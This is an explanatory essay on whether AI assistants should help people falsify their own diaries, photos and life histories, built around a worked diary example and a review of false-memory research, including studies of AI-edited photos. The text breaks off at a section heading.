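# Should AI assistants help people falsify their own diaries, photos and personal histories?

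## What people ask for, and what counts as falsifying

A personal record is a diary, photo, log, letter or written history that a person keeps about their own life. People altered such records long before computers by tearing out pages, cutting former partners out of photographs and writing memoirs more flattering than the facts. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can now make similar changes in seconds, without visible cuts. Much of what people ask for is copy-editing, but some requests would produce a false account of the person's own past. Whether an assistant should help with those is a question for memory research, ethics and law, as well as for the companies that write the assistants' rules.

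For example, Ana keeps a diary in an app on her laptop. Last night she quarrelled with her sister over who should look after their father, and she shouted. She wrote that down before bed. This morning she asks an assistant to rewrite the entry so that she did not shout. Her request leaves out almost everything the assistant would need to know to judge it.

Much depends on what happens to last night's text. If the assistant puts the new version in a separate file, Ana has two accounts of one evening, and anyone who finds both will see that they disagree. If the new version permanently replaces the old one, she has overwritten the entry. She could also annotate the entry by adding a later comment or correction and leaving the original readable: "Next morning: I was exhausted, and I'm ashamed of how loud I got."

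Labels also matter. If Ana heads the new version "How I wish I had behaved", no reader will mistake it for a report. Without the heading, it reads as her account of what happened, and she has falsified the entry because she knows it didn't happen that way. Falsifying a personal record means changing or creating it so that it presents as true something its maker knows or believes is untrue. This definition doesn't depend on whether the original survives. Ana falsifies her diary if she files a false version next to the true one, but not if she types the right date over a wrong one.

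An hour from now, the entry's reader is Ana herself, who still remembers the shouting. In ten years, the reader may be her later self, meaning Ana at a time when she may not remember changing the entry. By then she might "remember" keeping her voice down. That would be a false memory, an experience of remembering something that did not happen or happened differently. Or she might remember nothing about her own voice and believe what she reads in the diary. That would be a false belief about the past, because she would accept that an event happened without any experience of remembering it. If she pictures herself speaking calmly in her father's kitchen, she has to judge whether the picture comes from the kitchen, the diary or her imagination. The mental process of working out where a remembered detail came from is called source monitoring. If the false entry changes a memory she still had,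 psychologists call this the misinformation effect, in which misleading information that a person meets after an event distorts their memory of it.

The reader may also be someone else. Ana's sister was in the kitchen and has her own memory of it, but she may find it hard to dispute a diary entry dated that same night. If the sisters ever go to court over their father's care or estate, the judge, who wasn't there, may have little besides the diary to go on. Downstream deception means misleading other people who later rely on an altered record. Ana can do this without intending to, since she may only have wanted to feel better.

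### Falsifying and its neighbours

Several other things that Ana might do to the entry resemble falsifying it, and people ask for them in much the same words.

| What Ana does | Example | Does she falsify the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects an error | She wrote "Tuesday", remembers that it was Monday, and changes the day | No, because she believes the new text |
| Annotates | She adds a dated comment under the original | No, if she believes the comment |
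| Deletes | She removes the entry | No, though removing a single sentence can falsify what remains |
| Edits cosmetically | She has the assistant fix spelling and split a long sentence | No, as long as the meaning stays put |
| Writes labelled fiction | She heads a new text "How I wish I had behaved" | No, as long as the label stays attached |
| Falsifies | The entry now reads "I kept my voice down", without a label | Yes |

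Whether Ana is correcting her diary or falsifying it depends on what she believes, which the assistant cannot observe. "Take out the shouting, I didn't really shout" could come from someone who has decided on reflection that "shouted" was too strong a word. It could equally come from someone who wants the diary to describe a better evening than the one she had. If Ana sincerely believes the correction and is wrong, her diary becomes false although she has not falsified it. The definition concerns what a person is doing, and an honest mistake is a different act from a lie, though this result will seem odd to anyone who cares mainly about the accuracy of diaries. In the original case, Ana's belief is not in doubt, because she concedes in her request that she shouted.

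Ana can also falsify the record with an annotation, for example by writing "I exaggerated last night, I never raised my voice" under the old entry when she knows that she did. But unlike with a silent rewrite, a later reader has both statements and can weigh them. Deletion is harder to classify. If Ana deletes the whole entry, she makes no claim about the evening. But if she cuts only the sentence about her own shouting and leaves the description of her sister's, the remaining sentences are all true, yet together they describe a quarrel in which only her sister shouted.

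Whether an invented diary entry counts as fiction or falsification depends on where it is labelled as fiction. Ana may tell the assistant that she only wants a writing exercise and then paste the result into her diary under last night's date. The label is then only in the chat, which readers of the diary won't see.

Cosmetic editing is close to falsifying, and an assistant can slip from one into the other without being asked. Changing "I shouted at her" to "I raised my voice" alters the style, but it also changes how loud the writer says they were.

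### What assistants can do with text, images and histories

Experiments show that large language models, the systems behind these assistants, can easily change a text's meaning while tidying it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all from 2021, using an expert's feedback. Even when the instructions allowed only grammar edits, the models altered the meaning. One student had concluded that "perhaps" America was not ready for such cars. The grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would have to wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The models were small and cheap, and the essays were argumentative, so the result applies to diaries only by analogy.

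*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) studied writing closer to Ana's entry. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 first-person stories under three different instructions. When asked simply to improve a story, the models used words such as "I" and "my" about 9% less often and contractions 31% less often. They also wrote fewer clauses of action and perception ("I walked", "I saw"), used "because" less, and added many more phrases like "looking back". Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the stylistic changes by about a third. They then kept nearly all of the action clauses but still added hindsight. An entry that Ana wrote while angry could therefore come back sounding as if she had written it after calming down.

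Van Nuenen compared the originals with the rewrites using an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The averages were between 0.84 and 0.90, against 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and van Nuenen concluded that the models had changed form much more than content. These scores suggest that the rewrites kept the gist, but the measure scores whole stories, which averaged 244 words, so reversing a single detail, as in "I did not shout", would probably hardly change the score. If Ana asks only for tidier prose and the rewrite makes her seem calmer, she has falsified nothing, at least until she notices the change and keeps it.

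Some tools are designed to produce the calmer version. For *Rewriting the Self* (2026), people read first-person accounts of their own problems that an AI had recast in a more positive light. Many felt that the text no longer fully represented them, though one participant said it made clearer "the person that I want to be". Another distinguished the AI's restatement of her problem from its positive reframing. The same distinction would help with Ana's entry, because a restatement can be wrong about what happened that evening in a way that a hopeful interpretation cannot. Participants particularly disliked finding solutions and plans written in the first person. If an AI added "I will apologise tomorrow" to Ana's diary, the entry would record a resolution she may never have made.

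Day One, a journal app, is the existing product closest to what Ana asked for. It lets Mac users connect their diaries to Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants, though they have to switch on access for each journal. The assistant can then search entries, write new ones and replace the text of old ones; one sample request is "Update yesterday's entry to add more details". It can also backdate a new entry, which is useful for someone who forgot to write about a trip. Ana needs only these functions. A user can't tell from the company's guide whether the app keeps the text that an update replaces. With *Daily Chat*, an experimental Day One feature, the user talks about the day and the software turns the conversation into an entry. If Ana used it, her diary would never hold a version in her own words, and the chat would be the nearest thing to an original.

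Photo editing has also moved from correction towards invention. Google (2026) lets users of its photo library ask for edits by voice or text, including opening a friend's eyes or making the friend smile, and the software works from other pictures of the same person. One of Google's sample requests is "Remove Riley's sunglasses, open my eyes, make Engel smile and open her eyes." Most people would call opening Engel's eyes cosmetic, because they were open for nearly the whole party and the camera caught a blink. The smile is harder to classify. It corrects bad timing if Engel was laughing a second earlier, but it gives the photo's owner a false record of her evening if she had been crying. As with text, the tool may also change more than the user wanted. Smith (2026), in *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, found that it had altered her face as well.

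Photos have a protection that a typed diary usually lacks. Google attaches Content Credentials, a digital label showing an image's origin and edit history, to edited pictures. Google calls the label permanent, but Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *I'm happy even though it's not real*, a study of people editing their own photos, caution that an edit's history may not stay with the picture. For Ana's diary, the equivalent would be a saved earlier version or a line stating that an assistant rewrote the entry the next morning.

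Histories and timelines differ from both because the assistant often composes them from other records. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) covers 45 systems for tracking and reflecting on one's emotional life. Thirteen support journaling, and three of those turn entries into images. Two others organise life logs, the running records that phones and wearable cameras collect, into graphs of memories or events. *StorySage* (2025) presents a system that helps people write an autobiography through conversation. Consumer products do some of this too. According to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Gemini can, with permission, combine information from a user's email, photos, YouTube and searches. The tools in Day One's *AI Features* summarise a day from its entries, places and calendar events, or gather the entries for one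 date across several years.

A history can mislead even if every line in it is true. Ana could ask for "the story of me and my sister" with every quarrel left out. Invented entries can also mislead her later, because software that summarises a diary can't distinguish them from honest ones unless something marks them. If Ana invents a calm evening today, it could appear in a cheerful summary she reads in ten years without seeing the diary itself. Her other records might contradict it, such as the midnight message apologising to her sister for yelling, unless an agent with access to her accounts had changed that too.

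### Why "it only concerns me" is uncertain

Ana can reply to anyone who objects that the diary is hers, she wrote it for herself, and what she does with it is nobody else's business. She sees her request as self-regarding, meaning that its foreseeable effects fall mainly on the person making it. That is probably true for a great many diaries. Whether it is true for this one depends on how her request would affect people who have no part in the conversation with the assistant.

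One of the people a false diary entry could mislead is Ana herself in ten years. The request seems to concern only Ana because she will still be the same person, but by then she may know less than she does now, and nobody can ask her future self what she would want. Would the false entry change what she remembers? Would having made the change herself protect her from that? If not, may she mislead her later self, just as she may spend that later self's savings?

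The edit Ana asked for, to her own conduct, can also change how the entry shows her sister. Suppose that in last night's version Ana shouted and her sister left in tears. If the assistant removes the shouting, her sister appears to leave in tears over nothing. The same goes for Engel, whose smile is in someone else's photo library. Does a person who appears in another's private record have any claim on how truthfully it shows them, even if they never see it?

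Finally, Ana's diary may have readers she has no reason to expect. In September 2017 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in his private notes about the company's dealings with Elon Musk: "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". Fortune (2026) reported that more than eight years later, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted those notes in the order that sent Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to trial. The case is unusual and doesn't show how often courts read diaries. Custody disputes and contested wills are more ordinary reasons for a court to read one, and Ana has a father in need of care and a sister who disagrees with her about it. How likely does such a reader have to be before the effect on them counts as foreseeable and the request is no longer Ana's business alone?

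## How a false record changes what its owner remembers

When Ana opens her diary in ten years, she will have no mental recording of the quarrel to check the entry against. Most psychologists who study memory think that people reconstruct an event when they recall it, using whatever traces of it survive, general knowledge, guesses about what must have happened, and things they have since heard, read or imagined. The result is usually good enough for everyday life, but it can include details from a false diary entry or an altered photo, and the person may be unable to tell them from the real ones.

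### From the page to the memory

Suppose Ana has by then forgotten most of the evening. She still remembers the kitchen, her sister's face and an argument about their father. She reads "I kept my voice down" and pictures the scene, this time with herself speaking quietly. Reading an honest diary works the same way, and it can bring back real events that its owner hasn't thought about for decades.

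People often absorb misleading details without noticing. In a classic experiment described in the review *Visual memory*, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. Viewers who heard that the cars "contacted" each other estimated 32 miles per hour on average, and those who heard "smashed" estimated 41. The higher estimates might only have been different guesses, but the wording also affected which visual details people reported a week later, and some reported broken glass. This is an example of the misinformation effect, produced here by changing a single verb.

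Each time Ana rereads the entry, the calm version of the evening will come to mind more easily, and people tend to trust what comes easily. Early experiments on invented childhood events show how this can build up. According to *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, researchers interviewed 51 students three times about real childhood events, which their parents had supplied, and one invented event, such as spilling a punch bowl at a wedding. Nobody recalled the invented event in the first interview, but 18% did in the second and 25% in the third. Their recall of the real events also rose, from 89% to 95%. Repeatedly going over the past therefore brought back true memories and produced false ones, and a student who suddenly remembered an event could not tell from that experience alone whether it had happened.

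In the last step, source monitoring, people evaluate what has come to mind and then classify it as something they experienced or as imagination, a dream or a fantasy (Wade, Garry and colleagues, *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*). They usually do this quickly and without being aware of it. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) lists the clues people can use: how much sensory detail and context the image has, whether it is plausible, whether other knowledge supports it, and whether they remember having imagined it. People can also be more or less strict about what they accept as a memory.

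Ana's calm evening would do well on most of these tests. It takes place in a kitchen she knows, with a sister she can picture in detail, and it matches her diary. If she remembers asking an assistant for the change, she can tell the scene is false. If she has forgotten, she could easily mistake her mental picture of the evening for a memory. Even if she pictures nothing, she may still form a false belief about what happened.

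### Doctored childhood photographs

The best-known test of a false photo's effect on memory dates from 2002, and Fstoppers' *How a Doctored Photo Created False Memories* (2026) describes it in detail. Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry, Don Read and Stephen Lindsay recruited 20 students in Wellington, New Zealand, through relatives who could confirm that the student had never ridden in a hot-air balloon. The relatives also supplied childhood photos. The researchers cut the student and at least one family member out of these photos and pasted them into a picture of a balloon basket. Each student received a booklet of four photos, three real and one fake, and talked about them in three interviews over one to two weeks.

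Besides showing the picture, the interviewer reassured students who remembered nothing about the balloon that many people can't recall childhood events at first. She then used guided imagery, asking them to close their eyes, imagine being in the basket, and think about who was there, what the weather was like and what they could see over the side. Students also took the booklet home and spent a few minutes each night trying to remember.

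Seven of the 20 students reported some memory of the ride by the end of the first interview, and ten did by the end of the third. The researchers classed four of those ten memories as clear, because the student described the ride itself with details that weren't in the photo. They classed the other six as partial, because the student elaborated on feelings or on who was there but did not claim to remember going up. The ten students were on average 44.5% confident that the ride had happened, and the four with clear memories averaged 66.7%. For real events that they remembered, students averaged 90.8%.

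The famous 50% is therefore a result for a fake photo combined with guided imagery. Wade's team had no group that saw the photo without guided imagery, so their experiment can't separate the two effects, but other details suggest that much of the false memory came from imagination. Less than a third of what students reported about the ride was visible in the picture. In a later balloon experiment, which used both photos and written descriptions, Wade and colleagues noted that nobody reported anything false until guided imagery began. The photo seems mainly to have convinced students that the ride took place, after which they imagined the details themselves.

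*Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, by Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues, repeated the procedure in Norway with a ride on a Viking ship. Eight of the 20 participants developed partial or clear false beliefs or memories, according to Fstoppers. The replication makes it unlikely that the New Zealand result was a fluke, but both studies are too small to give a precise rate. The New Zealand result of ten people out of 20 would fit a true rate anywhere between about 30% and 70%.

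False text, such as a diary entry, may distort memory more than a false photo does. Garry and Wade tested this in 2005 with 44 young adults, giving some the doctored balloon photo and others a written description of about 45 words. In the figures that Brewin and Andrews collected, 50% of the photo group and 82% of the description group reported some kind of false recollection. One explanation is that a photo fixes what the balloon looked like and who was in it, while a description lets people fill in those details from their own lives.

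In their later experiment, Wade and colleagues gave 53 people both the photo and the description and varied which came first. By the end, about two-thirds of those who began with the description had false images or memories, compared with about two-fifths of those who began with the photo. One participant remembered the heat of the flame and the burner operator's gloves. Another remembered a family picnic before the flight and being scared of the pilot. At the first interview, however, when each person had seen only one of the two, the description was no more effective than the photo, although it had been in 2005. Wade and colleagues suggest that the earlier descriptions may have been more persuasive because they named the student's home town. Text can evidently produce false memories, but it remains unclear whether it is generally more powerful than a photo.

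Even a genuine photo can make people more likely to remember something that never happened. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which people heard an invented account of putting Slime, a gooey toy, in a teacher's desk at school. Half of them also received a real class photo from that year. The photo showed nothing of the prank, but 65% of the people who received it formed false memories, compared with 23% of those who didn't. The familiar faces presumably made the scene easier to imagine. Photos kept beside a false diary entry could have the same effect. Even if Ana left her pictures of her father's kitchen unaltered, they might make a false account of the quarrel easier to "remember".

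### Diary entries and witness statements

Adults remember little of early childhood, so a researcher's invented story about a balloon ride at age six competes with few real memories, but diaries mostly record events their owner once knew well. Jemison and Erickson (1991), in *Relations among measures of autobiographical memory*, had students record one event from each day for 12 weeks. About five months later, the students had to pick out their own events from a list that included other students' events. They did well overall but accepted about 11% of the other students' events as their own.

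Conway, Collins and colleagues (1996), in *Recollections of true and false autobiographical memories*, studied two diarists who recorded both true and false events and thoughts for five months. Seven months later, the diarists recognised the true ones at a high rate. That is reassuring about memory in general, but the relevant measure for a falsified diary is how often its owner accepts a false entry, because someone who believed every word in the diary would also recognise every true entry.

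These tests probably make people look more vigilant than they would be at home. The participants were judging which entries were genuine, whereas Ana will open her diary to find out what happened that year. The false items in Jemison and Erickson's test also came from other people's lives, while Ana's edit would change one sentence about her voice and leave her own father, sister and kitchen in place. *Recognition accuracy for original and altered verbal memory reports in older adults* (2009) comes closer to her case. In that study, 33 people described events from their lives and, a year later, judged whether original and altered versions of their descriptions were authentic. Accuracy was high for some of the material. The researchers expected accuracy to depend partly on how plausible the alteration was, and Ana's is very plausible because she doesn't usually shout.

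Other researchers have altered people's own statements and then tested whether their memories changed to match. Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?* describes two such experiments, which Kevin Cochran, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues published in 2016. In the first, 186 people watched a slideshow in which a thief stole a woman's wallet. They then answered questions a police officer might ask, such as what colour the thief's jacket was. Fifteen minutes later, the researchers showed them their answers, with three secretly changed. After another fifteen minutes, the participants answered the original questions again.

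Most participants had not noticed any change, and their new answers moved towards the false ones. The changes were moderate. The Psychonomic Society's *Mistaking a murderer* explains that participants had chosen each answer from 15 options, such as 15 colour swatches for the jacket, and the researchers moved an answer four places along. Someone who had picked light blue would see a colour four swatches away.

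In the second experiment, 379 people made a choice that is harder to mistake. They saw a man steal a car radio and then picked him out of six photos. The researchers showed some of them a different man as if he were their choice and asked why they had picked him. Nearly half noticed the switch, and only 13% of those changed their choice when they saw the line-up again. Of those who missed it, more than half changed their choice, most of them to the man the researchers had shown them.

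These statements resemble a falsified diary because the participants believed that the false words were their own. They had no relative or experimenter to doubt, only what they seemed to have said themselves half an hour earlier. Whether they caught the alteration made a large difference, at least in the line-up, and the chance of catching it probably shrinks as the original memory fades. In a 2014 Maastricht study mentioned in Scientific American, witnesses often missed such switches, particularly after 48 hours. But a stranger's jacket in a slideshow means nothing to the person watching, while Ana shouted at her own sister and was ashamed of it the next morning. She would probably notice the false sentence next week, but nobody has run the experiment with a ten-year gap.

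### Photos edited with AI

Researchers spent hours in Photoshop making fake photos of balloon rides. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first experiments on how AI-made edits affect memory. The team, mostly from the MIT Media Lab, recruited 200 people in the United States, aged 20 to 73. Participants believed they would be giving feedback on an image filter. They first spent two minutes looking through 24 photos, including a wedding, holiday views, news pictures and a portrait of an astronaut, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes.

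After the game, four groups of 50 participants each saw a different second set of images. One group saw the same photos again. Another saw five-second videos that AI had made from those photos. A third saw the photos after AI had edited 12 of the 24, for example by changing a woman's expression, adding a military vehicle or altering the time of day. The last saw videos made from that partly edited set. Everyone then answered "agree", "disagree" or "unsure" to a question about each original photo, such as whether the bride had been smiling, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted each wrong answer as a false memory.

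The table gives the average share of wrong answers about the 12 photos that had an edited version.

| Detail in question | Same photos | Videos of the same photos | AI-edited photos | Videos of AI-edited photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 photos | 18.9% | 23.7% | 31.4% | 38.7% |
| People | 19.0% | 24.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Objects | 15.6% | 18.7% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
| Surroundings | 9.5% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 33.3% |

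People who saw edited photos made 1.67 times as many errors as those who saw the originals twice, and people who saw videos of edited photos made 2.05 times as many. The video group was also more confident in its errors, averaging 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in the comparison group. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) report the same main results in the conference version, published the following year. All four groups did equally well on the 12 unedited photos, so the gap came from the edits rather than from a difference in the groups' memories.

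The evidence that video makes an edited photo more misleading is weaker. The researchers did not report a statistically significant difference in errors between edited photos and videos made from them, though correct answers fell significantly, from 54% with the photos to 44% with the videos. Turning unedited photos into videos raised errors only slightly, and not significantly.

Edits to people produced the most errors, but participants also made more mistakes about people when they had seen only the originals. Relative to the error rate for the originals, errors about the surroundings rose most. The researchers put this increase at 2.2 times, but their averages, 9.5% and 33.3%, give 3.5 times. Adding or removing objects made little difference in still photos and much more in videos. Each comparison rests on only a few pictures, so a single one, such as a memorable bride or a subtle stop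 sign, could have shaped the result. Even so, the largest jump in errors for still photos came from edits to people, which include making a friend such as Engel smile.

Every picture in the second set was labelled as enhanced, and errors still rose. A general notice therefore isn't enough to prevent errors, though it may reduce them. That wasn't tested, because no group saw the edited pictures without a label. Participants knew that a filter might have changed something, but not what. Scepticism towards the media and familiarity with AI filters made no significant difference. Younger participants made slightly more errors than older ones.

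The experiment measured a more modest effect than the phrase "implanting false memories" suggests. Participants misremembered details of pictures they had looked at for about five seconds each, but none came to remember a wedding they had never attended. This is the misinformation effect, produced with AI-generated misinformation. A wrong answer counted as a false memory whether the participant vividly pictured the wrong expression on the bride's face or just guessed. Even people who had seen only the original pictures got almost one question in five wrong.

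The photos also came from strangers' lives, and the procedure took minutes. Someone looking at an edited photo of their own party could spot a false smile with the help of other memories of the evening, friends who were there and perhaps a dozen other pictures. But they may also look at that photo every year for decades, while the memories that could contradict it fade. Pataranutaporn and colleagues expect repeated viewing to strengthen the effect, but they did not test this or measure how long the errors last. Unlike people who alter their own photos, the study's participants hadn't edited the pictures themselves.

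More recent work extends the finding to text, though not to private records. Yildirim (2026), in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*, mentions a 2025 study in which both deepfakes and AI-written texts produced false memories of invented political scandals. The false memories reduced people's intention to vote. People hear about political scandals rather than live through them, so they would have less to check an invented one against than Ana has for a quarrel in her father's kitchen.

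### Do people remember the false event or only believe it?

Psychologists disagree about how often experiments like the balloon study produce real memories, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as one. Brewin and Andrews reviewed the research on false childhood events and distinguished three things that other researchers had often treated as one: believing that an event happened, having an experience of recollecting it, such as a mental image, and being confident that the recollection is accurate. They required both recollection and confidence for a full memory. Across the implantation studies, in which researchers back up an invented event with false evidence from a relative or a doctored photo, an average of 47% of participants had some recollective experience, but only 15% had a full memory by that standard. In the balloon study, the figures were 50% and 20%.

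The distinction matters because people sometimes say they remember something when they only believe it happened. In one study that Brewin and Andrews cite, two-thirds of participants seemed to report remembering nonexistent footage of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. When the researchers questioned them more closely, 80% of these apparent memories turned out to be beliefs. The participants thought they must have seen the footage but didn't recall watching it.

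Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) objected strongly in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*. Several of them, including Wade, Garry and Loftus, had run the experiments in question. They cited an analysis by Alan Scoboria and colleagues, later published in 2017, which pooled participants' accounts from eight implantation studies and rated them on one scale. By that measure, 22% of participants had complete or substantial false memories and another 9% had partial ones. The analysis covered 423 accounts, according to *False memories in forensic psychology*, so it carries far more weight than any study of 20 people.

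The two sides' estimates differ less than their tone suggests. Andrews and Brewin (2016), in *False Memories and Free Speech*, read the same then-unpublished analysis as finding 11% in one strict category and 9% in another. Counting both gives 20%, and their own figure of 15% is roughly midway between that and the 11% from the first category alone. They also had evidence that researchers credit participants with memories the participants don't report. In one study, when observers thought someone had remembered the false event, the participant did not report a memory in 41% of cases. The opposite mistake was much rarer, at 9%. Together the figures suggest that between one in ten and one in four people form a rich false memory under these conditions, and that a larger group ends up with vague images or a belief that the event happened.

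It is less clear whether those conditions exaggerate or understate the risk outside the laboratory. Nash and colleagues think the experiments influence memory less than real life can, because a graduate student meets a volunteer only a few times over a week or two, and false memories grow richer with each meeting. They therefore reject 15% as an upper limit. Andrews and Brewin reply that the experiments exert a strong influence, because researchers use false testimony from relatives who were supposedly present, and often a doctored photo as well. A therapist who suspects a forgotten childhood event can press a patient to remember it but can't confirm that it happened, because the therapist wasn't there.

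Neither side had diaries in mind, but the argument also applies to Ana's. If trusted eyewitness evidence is what drives false memories in the laboratory, as Andrews and Brewin suspect, then her false entry resembles the laboratory studies more closely than therapy does, because it is an eyewitness account in her own words, dated the same night. Her edit is also easier to accept as a memory than an invented balloon ride, because it changes only one detail of an evening that really took place. She is under less pressure, though. No interviewer will ask her to close her eyes and imagine speaking calmly, or send her home to work on it every night, but she may do some of this unprompted if the quarrel still troubles her.

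Other studies used neither relatives nor photos. Researchers told participants that, according to information about them, they had probably had some childhood experience, such as loving asparagus the first time they tried it. Participants became more inclined to believe this, but Brewin and Andrews found that average ratings rarely passed the midpoint between "definitely did not happen" and "definitely did happen". People had become less sure that the event was false, but were not convinced that it was true. Six of the eight sets of results with large increases in belief came from studies that also used guided imagery, in which people imagine the event, compared with one of the 11 with smaller increases. A sentence that Ana reads once and doesn't dwell on may therefore have little effect on what she believes. But her own diary carries more authority than feedback from a stranger, so these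 studies could also underestimate the effect on her.

People can also keep what feels like a memory of an event after they stop believing it happened. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, participants watched doctored videos that appeared to prove they had performed actions they had not. A few hours later the researchers told them the truth. Their belief fell substantially, but many still had images of doing those things that felt much like memories. If Ana's sister showed her the original diary entry, Ana might accept that she had shouted and still picture herself speaking quietly.

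For many purposes a false belief is enough, even without a false memory. Ten years on, Ana can tell her sister that she never raised her voice that night and has the diary to prove it, even if she can't picture the kitchen. Andrews and Brewin accept that false beliefs can do serious harm, such as when someone wrongly comes to believe that they were abused as a child. The measured effects are much smaller. In the studies that Brewin and Andrews reviewed, they are mostly slight changes in which foods people choose and how much of them they eat.

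## Whether knowing that you changed the record protects you

The students who remembered a balloon ride did not know that the photo was fake, and the witnesses who defended the wrong man as their choice thought they had picked him. Ana, however, asked for the false sentence herself and knows why she wanted it. That knowledge protects her only if she hasn't forgotten it and it comes to mind when she recalls the calm version of the evening.

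Researchers have mostly studied this question with films, childhood events and pictures of objects. They have people invent, imagine or lie about something, then ask them days or weeks later what was true.

### Inventing and imagining

Forced confabulation, which the psychologists Ackil and Zaragoza introduced in 1998, is one of the most common ways to study how inventing details affects memory. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on suggestion and lying, describes the method. Children and adults watched a film clip and then answered questions, some of them about things the clip had not shown. For example, an interviewer might ask what the thief had stolen when nobody had stolen anything. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other answered only when sure. A week later,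 the researchers asked everyone which details they had talked about and which they had seen. People in the first group claimed to have seen things they had made up.

In a later version, participants had to invent whole events. Few of them had false memories a week after the film, but after eight weeks they claimed to have seen their own inventions nearly half the time. The researchers used a recognition test at one week and a recall test at eight, so the rise may be partly due to the change of test. Still, these people knew they were guessing when they answered, and that knowledge often didn't protect them two months later. Ana has more to go on, because she was in the kitchen, while they had only seen a stranger's story once. Also, a question about a theft implies that there was one, whereas nobody has suggested to Ana that she spoke quietly.

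Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely to have happened, even when nobody claims that it did. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (Dudek and Polczyk, 2025) describes the procedure that Maryanne Garry and colleagues developed in 1996. Participants rated from 1 to 8 how likely it was that each of 40 events had happened to them in childhood. Two weeks later, they imagined four of eight events that they had rated as unlikely. The researchers then pretended to have lost the first forms and asked participants to rate the events again. Participants had become more confident that the imagined events had happened, an effect known as imagination inflation.

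Dudek and Polczyk found the effect again with 279 people, who imagined three childhood events, wrote down what they had pictured, and repeated the ratings about a week later. On an eight-point scale, confidence rose by 0.74 points for imagined events and by 0.18 for events they had not imagined. The difference is real but small, and it leaves most people far from convinced. Like Ana, and unlike participants in most false-memory experiments, these people produced the false scene themselves and knew it. But they were judging events from early childhood, as in the balloon studies.

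### Lying about your own past

Ana's edit is closer to lying than to daydreaming, since the new entry is written as if it were true. The results on lying are mixed. In early experiments by Danielle Polage, which Otgaar and colleagues summarise, people rated how likely certain events were to have happened to them before the age of ten. About two weeks later they told an experimenter that an unlikely one had happened, and a week after that they rated the events honestly. On average, they considered the event less likely after lying about it, perhaps because making up the whole story reminded them that they had no memory of it. But belief in the event rose in 10% to 16% of participants across two studies.

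In *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth*, Polage (2017) then separated composing a lie from telling it, which is useful for Ana because she has only written hers down. Forty-five students rated childhood events on the same eight-point scale, and Polage picked four that each student thought had probably not happened. The students prepared lies about two of the events by writing answers to questions about where they were, who was with them and how they felt. They then tried to convince an interviewer that one of these two events had happened, and did the same for the third event with a lie they had to invent on the spot. The fourth event was a control that they neither prepared nor told.

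| What the student did with the false event | Average rise in belief after two weeks |
|---|---|
| Prepared it in writing and told it | 1.51 |
| Told it without preparation | 1.02 |
| Prepared it in writing only | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.44 |

In Polage's study, telling a lie about an event significantly raised students' belief that it had happened, but only preparing one did not. This is somewhat reassuring for someone who falsifies a private diary, though 45 students are too few to rule out a modest effect of writing. Ratings in the control condition also rose, probably because Polage had chosen events with very low ratings, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again. Most of the events started at around 2, so even those that students had prepared and told lies about ended up, on average, on the "did not happen" side of the scale.

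The 2017 rise and the earlier fall are hard to reconcile. The students in the later study waited two weeks instead of one, which gave them longer to forget the effort of lying, but the studies differ in too many other ways to say that this was the reason. The experiments do rule out the general claim that people come to believe their own lies.

Polage suggests that telling a lie matters because it settles the story and gives the liar a reason to stick to it. This would apply to Ana if she told her sister the calm version and showed her the diary as proof. In an earlier study, Polage also found that people who felt worse about lying were more likely to believe their lies afterwards, possibly because believing them removed the discomfort. That may be a risk for Ana too, since she wants the entry changed because she is ashamed of it.

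### Denying and describing

The false entry could deny something that happened ("I didn't shout") or describe something that didn't ("I put my cup down and told her quietly that I couldn't do every weekend"). Otgaar and Baker (2018), in *When lying changes memory for the truth*, argue from a review of the research that a lie's effect on memory depends on which kind it is.

The experiment most relevant to Ana's choice is by Kathleen Vieira and Sean Lane. In the thesis version, *The truth about lying* (Vieira, 2012), participants studied pictures of objects, then told the truth or lied about these and other objects, either by describing them or by denying that they had seen them. After 48 hours, they remembered their false descriptions of unseen objects well, but were much worse at remembering their false denials of objects they had studied. The published study had only 24 participants, according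 to PsyBlog's *Lying*, but in later experiments, people who falsely denied details of a video similarly tended to forget that they had talked about those details at all. Researchers have since found this denial-induced forgetting with pictures, virtual reality and everyday actions, according to Otgaar and colleagues.

In these studies, people mainly forget the conversation in which they denied the event, and the evidence that they forget the event itself is weaker. This suggests that Ana might remember shouting but forget asking for the edit. She would then have a true memory that conflicts with her diary and no reason to distrust the diary. One experiment in the review is consistent with this. People who had watched a car crash and falsely denied details of it were more willing, a week later, to accept false information about their own interview.

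A lie can also weaken the true memory by leaving it unused. People who pretend to have forgotten a crime later remember less about it than people who reported it honestly. But Otgaar and colleagues note that the pretenders remember about as much as people who weren't questioned at the start. Pretending itself therefore seems to do little damage. The honest group had the advantage of going over the facts, and an honest diary gives its owner the same advantage each time she reads it. If Ana overwrites the entry, she may still remember shouting, but she will no longer have the page that would have refreshed that memory, and reading the new entry will rehearse a false version of the evening.

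### What an assistant adds

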